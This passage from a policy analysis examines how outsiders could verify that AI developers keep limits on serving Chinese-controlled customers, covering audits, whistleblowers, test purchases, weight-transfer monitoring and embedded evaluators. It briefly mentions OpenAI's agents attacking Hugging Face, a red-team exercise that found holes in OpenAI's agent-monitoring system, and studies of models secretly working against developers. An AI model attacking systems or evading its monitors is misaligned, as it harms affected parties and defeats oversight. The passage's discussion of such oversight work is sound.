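Scher and Thiergart also suggest that countries could test each other's models, without seeing them, in a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of a processor that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other.

The same method could check a customer list. The provider would load its customers' names, the auditor would load an ownership database, and the program would report only how many customers had excluded owners. Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions of the technology to be available soon, but warned that existing AI chips might not withstand a well-resourced state. Matching two lists should be easier because it doesn't require AI chips. The main weakness is that the program can check only the list it receives, and a dishonest provider would leave some names out.

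#### Tracking copies of the weights

The survey's proposals are more directly useful for weight transfers. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre, then monitoring the data centre closely. They also discuss limiting how fast data can leave a group of chips, so that the chips can send out text answers but can't usefully join a larger training run elsewhere.

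Such a limit would also slow down anyone copying the weights. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at about 1 terabyte. At 1 megabyte per second, copying them out would take more than 11 days, which would give a monitor time to notice.

However, a monitor can't prove that no other copy of a model exists. Barnett argues that a model's owner may be unable to prove to other states that it has deleted every copy, even if it has. For the same reason, an inspector who confirmed that Claude's weights are in a particular building in Virginia couldn't rule out a copy in Shenzhen.

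#### Checks that rely on people and records

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Scher (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing prohibited AI research. Its framework is a draft agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The list is more useful for customer limits than the work on chips is, because research, like customer access, can leave little physical trace.

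One of his proposals is that at least five employees from different divisions sign statements that no prohibited research is going on. For a country limit, the heads of sales, finance, security and cloud partnerships could each sign a statement every quarter that they know of no excluded customer. This wouldn't prove much, but it would take almost no effort and give each of them a reason to ask questions before signing.

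Scher also proposes full-time auditors inside AI companies. The US nuclear regulator has had resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor at an AI company could read customer records as well as research plans, if the agreement allowed it.

The table applies these mechanisms to customer limits, a use most of them were not designed for. The last column is an assessment of that use.

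| Mechanism | What it observes | Secrets it could expose | Readiness | Can it show who is served? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | What each chip runs | Models, code and data | Unsolved technical problems | No |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Models, code and data | Needs new devices and analysis | No |
| Analog sensors and re-running | Power use and samples of work | Models, code and data | Unsolved technical problems | No, but might reveal unbilled use |
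| Bandwidth limits | Data leaving a group of chips | Few | Minor changes to existing technology | No, but they slow weight transfers |
| Protected list matching | Customer names and owners | Few, if the protection works | Untested for this purpose | Yes, if the list is complete |
| Whistleblowers | What staff know | Whatever they disclose | Close to ready | Yes |
| Interviews | What staff will say | Business plans and customer names | Established practice elsewhere | Yes, if staff are truthful |
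| National intelligence | Communications, payments and informants | Private data of many people | In use for other purposes | Often, but hard to publish |
| Signed staff statements | What signatories admit to knowing | Few | Needs only a company's consent | Weakly |
| Resident auditors | Records and daily work | Customer and business secrets | Established practice elsewhere | Yes, with access to customer records |

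Scher and Thiergart concluded that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research before they could be used. But they also pointed out that more access can often make up for missing technology. This helps with checking customer limits, because an auditor who is allowed to read the customer database doesn't need a new kind of chip.

### Audits and public reports

An auditor would have to pick accounts at random from the customer list and trace their owners, to see whether any are customers the provider said it would exclude. The list could also be incomplete, so the auditor would have to pick payments at random and check that each matches an account on the list. The auditor should also examine all the largest accounts, because one customer like ByteDance matters more than thousands of hobbyists.

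Companies guard their customer lists closely, but financial auditors already read clients' sales contracts under a duty of confidentiality. Partners' records would be harder to access. Anthropic could hire an auditor for its own accounts, but Amazon and Google would have to agree before that auditor could examine sales of Claude on their clouds.

The amount of material to review is another problem. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI's offices, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents much less reliable than human researchers. An auditor with 10 million accounts to check might be tempted to do the same. Carefully reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen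 accounts would probably be more useful.

Public reporting would be cheaper. So far Anthropic has published only the share of revenue that came from customers it had flagged for violations of any kind. A standard report could state the following for each sales channel:

- how many accounts the provider checked for ownership
- how many it closed under its country rules, and how much they had paid
- how long it took to close an account after the first warning
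- how many customers won an appeal

The number of accounts a provider reports closing is hard to interpret alone. If closures rise from 1,000 to 5,000, the provider may have got better at finding excluded customers, or more of them may have signed up. A provider that never looks for excluded customers can truthfully report zero closures. The reports would be more informative if an outsider also estimated how many excluded customers the provider had missed.

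### What insiders could reveal

Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to implement, but are unsure how well these programmes would work. That depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

Whistleblowers are a better check on large, deliberate sales than on small mistakes. A secret contract with Alibaba would involve salespeople, lawyers, engineers and accountants, any of whom might report it. But if a reseller proxy gets 50 accounts past an automated check, probably nobody at the provider knows about it.

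Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A company that breaks its own country limit usually pays no penalty, so there would be no money to give whistleblowers. A company that misleads investors about its customers might be an exception, because securities law covers false statements to investors. In other cases, an outside body could offer a fixed reward and accept reports only about customer access, so that staff wouldn't have to reveal anything about the models.

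### Test purchases

In a test purchase, someone the rule excludes, or someone posing as such a person, applies for access to see whether the provider refuses. Scher's catalogue includes sting operations, though he means them for people who would join or supply a secret AI project. Researchers have tested DNA companies in a similar way.

The tester needs the provider's permission, because lying about who owns a company could breach the terms and might be fraud. The provider can give permission for a year without learning when the tests will happen or what names the testers will use. Companies have accepted similar tests of other controls. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

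#### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a provider wrongly accepts 5 percent of prohibited applications. One random test then has a 95 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. If the tests are independent, the chance that 59 in a row find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times, or about 4.9 percent. The chance of at least one wrong acceptance is therefore

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.951

or just over 95 percent. With 58 tests it would be just under. A more careful provider takes many more tests to catch.

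| Prohibited applications wrongly accepted | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If all 59 tests end in refusal, the error rate is probably below 5 percent, but it could easily be 1 percent. A provider with that rate would pass all 59 tests more than half the time.

#### When testers use the wrong route

The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the ways excluded customers apply. Suppose 90 percent of prohibited applications go directly to the developer, which wrongly accepts 1 percent of them. The other 10 percent go through a cloud partner, which wrongly accepts 41 percent. The overall error rate is still 5 percent.

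If all 59 testers apply directly, their chance of finding a wrong acceptance falls from 95 percent to 45 percent. If the developer's own checks were perfect, that chance would be zero, however many testers applied directly. Ten tests through the cloud partner would have a 99.5 percent chance of finding the problem. Testers should therefore set aside some tests for each known route instead of using only the most common one.

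Test applications can still miss routes that the testers don't know about. Before July 2026, a tester might not have thought to imitate a ByteDance engineer with a personal subscription. Evidence from whistleblowers and closed accounts can help by showing which routes people use. The tests must also be independent of one another. If all 59 applications name the same invented parent company, one blocklist entry could stop them all.

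Test purchases also reveal little about companies that a Chinese group acquired after the provider had properly accepted them as customers. An audit of existing accounts would be a better way to find them.

### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), argued mainly that AI models should improve more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same day to match the commitment on evaluators.

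According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei proposed giving evaluators desks, badges, company computers and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk teams. They would be able to publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

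The wording of Amodei's pledge could cover country limits. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that evaluators can check whether a company follows the "training, deployment, operational, and safeguards practices" it claims to follow. Anthropic claims to refuse Chinese-controlled customers, which is a deployment practice.

#### What Anthropic's evaluators may see

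The most direct check would be to examine a provider's customer data, but the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October don't let METR do this. Six METR employees got access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR therefore can't find out, for example, whether a hotel chain on the customer list has an owner in Macau.

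METR might still be able to examine the limit indirectly, for example by interviewing the staff who enforce it or checking that the ownership software runs on every new application. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. But METR has shown no sign of wanting to examine the limit. The reviews it published in October and November covered automated research, misaligned behaviour and the monitoring of AI agents.

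Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which reviews risks from biological and chemical weapons, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. METR is in the highest tier. Anthropic can require METR to make narrow redactions but can't veto its findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction.

In a May review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample. An outside reviewer willing to criticise Anthropic in this way would also be valuable for checking a country limit, if Anthropic let it see the records.

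#### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a description of their work, which focuses on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Outside customers aren't involved at either stage.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the firms' individual assignments, none of which concerns who may buy a model. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look at OpenAI's largest training run of a particular type and at its monitoring. Transluce will review alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models as they train.

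Critics thought OpenAI had given less than Altman promised, even within this scope. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations had no standard yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

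These restrictions would matter even more in a check on customers. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. If a salesperson mentioned a secret contract with Tencent and OpenAI didn't confirm it, Apollo would need records to prove it, and those are outside its assignment. It could at least report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

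Both companies could include country limits in outside evaluations without opening every customer file. They could let an evaluator choose 300 accounts at random, see the ownership records for those accounts only, and publish the number of mistakes. An evaluator that specialises in AI risks may not be the right choice, since tracing a company's owners is closer to accounting.

### Who should do the checking?

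No existing body has enough access, independence and power to punish a company that breaks its limits.

| Monitor | Access | Independence | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | What members agree to share | Low, because members are the companies it checks | Loss of membership at most |
| Private auditor | What its contract allows | Depends on who chooses and pays it | A critical report |
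| National government | Can compel records where the law allows | Independent of the company, but with its own political aims | Fines or prosecution where a law applies |
| International body | What states consent to | Independent of any one company, but exposed to disputes between states | Usually a report to its members |

Antitrust law makes it risky for an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum to share customer lists among its members, so such a body would be better suited to writing common definitions for public reports.

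Private auditors could start soonest, though they might depend too heavily on the companies they check. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that experts are concerned about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own evaluators. It also reports that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says, among other requirements, that an evaluator must hold no equity in the company. That helps, but the wish to have its contract renewed may still influence an auditor.

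A government could demand records from both the developer and its cloud partners, which no private auditor can do. But the government might also use those records for other purposes. Anthropic would have good reason to worry about giving officials its full customer list, given its dispute with the Pentagon. Foreign customers might also object.

An international body makes little sense for a limit that only American companies keep, since China would be unlikely to help check that they refuse Chinese customers. It would be more useful if both countries had agreed to restrict something. But even strong inspection powers may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit any site in a member country at short notice, and the country cannot refuse, but Scher notes that nobody has ever used this power.

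For now, the most practical arrangement is probably a private auditor that the company pays but doesn't choose. An industry body or government agency could assign auditors from an approved list and replace them every few years. The auditor would keep the customer names secret and publish its methods, its sample size and the number of mistakes it found.

### Does monitoring matter without penalties?

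Some would object that a critical report changes little if the company faces no consequences. Barnett lists weak deterrence and enforcement among the ways governments could lose their ability to restrain AI. Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier research would reduce it to 1 to 10 percent of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative.

Both are writing about laws, but a company can cancel a voluntary limit when it becomes inconvenient. If a mistake in enforcing such a limit led to a large fine, Anthropic could avoid the fine by dropping its ownership rule, and OpenAI would have another reason not to adopt one.

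Monitoring alone can sustain a shared limit if rivals would respond to a breach by abandoning their own limits. In the earlier numerical example of mutual restraint, the limit survived if rivals noticed secret sales within six quarters, and a reliable annual audit would reveal them within about four. But in November 2026 Anthropic's rivals had no ownership rules to abandon, so any pressure on Anthropic would have to come from staff, investors, officials or customers.

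Monitoring also helps a provider that means to keep its promise. If test purchases show that a cloud partner accepts 41 percent of prohibited applicants, that provider will want to fix the problem even without the threat of a fine. A dishonest provider may do nothing, or may drop the limit to avoid further embarrassment.

Penalties for false statements would address dishonesty without punishing companies for making a promise. A developer could still drop its limit openly, but it would be liable if it told investors or the public that it refused Chinese-controlled customers while knowingly serving them. Audits would make that knowledge easier to prove, because the company could not claim ignorance about customers an auditor had already identified to it.
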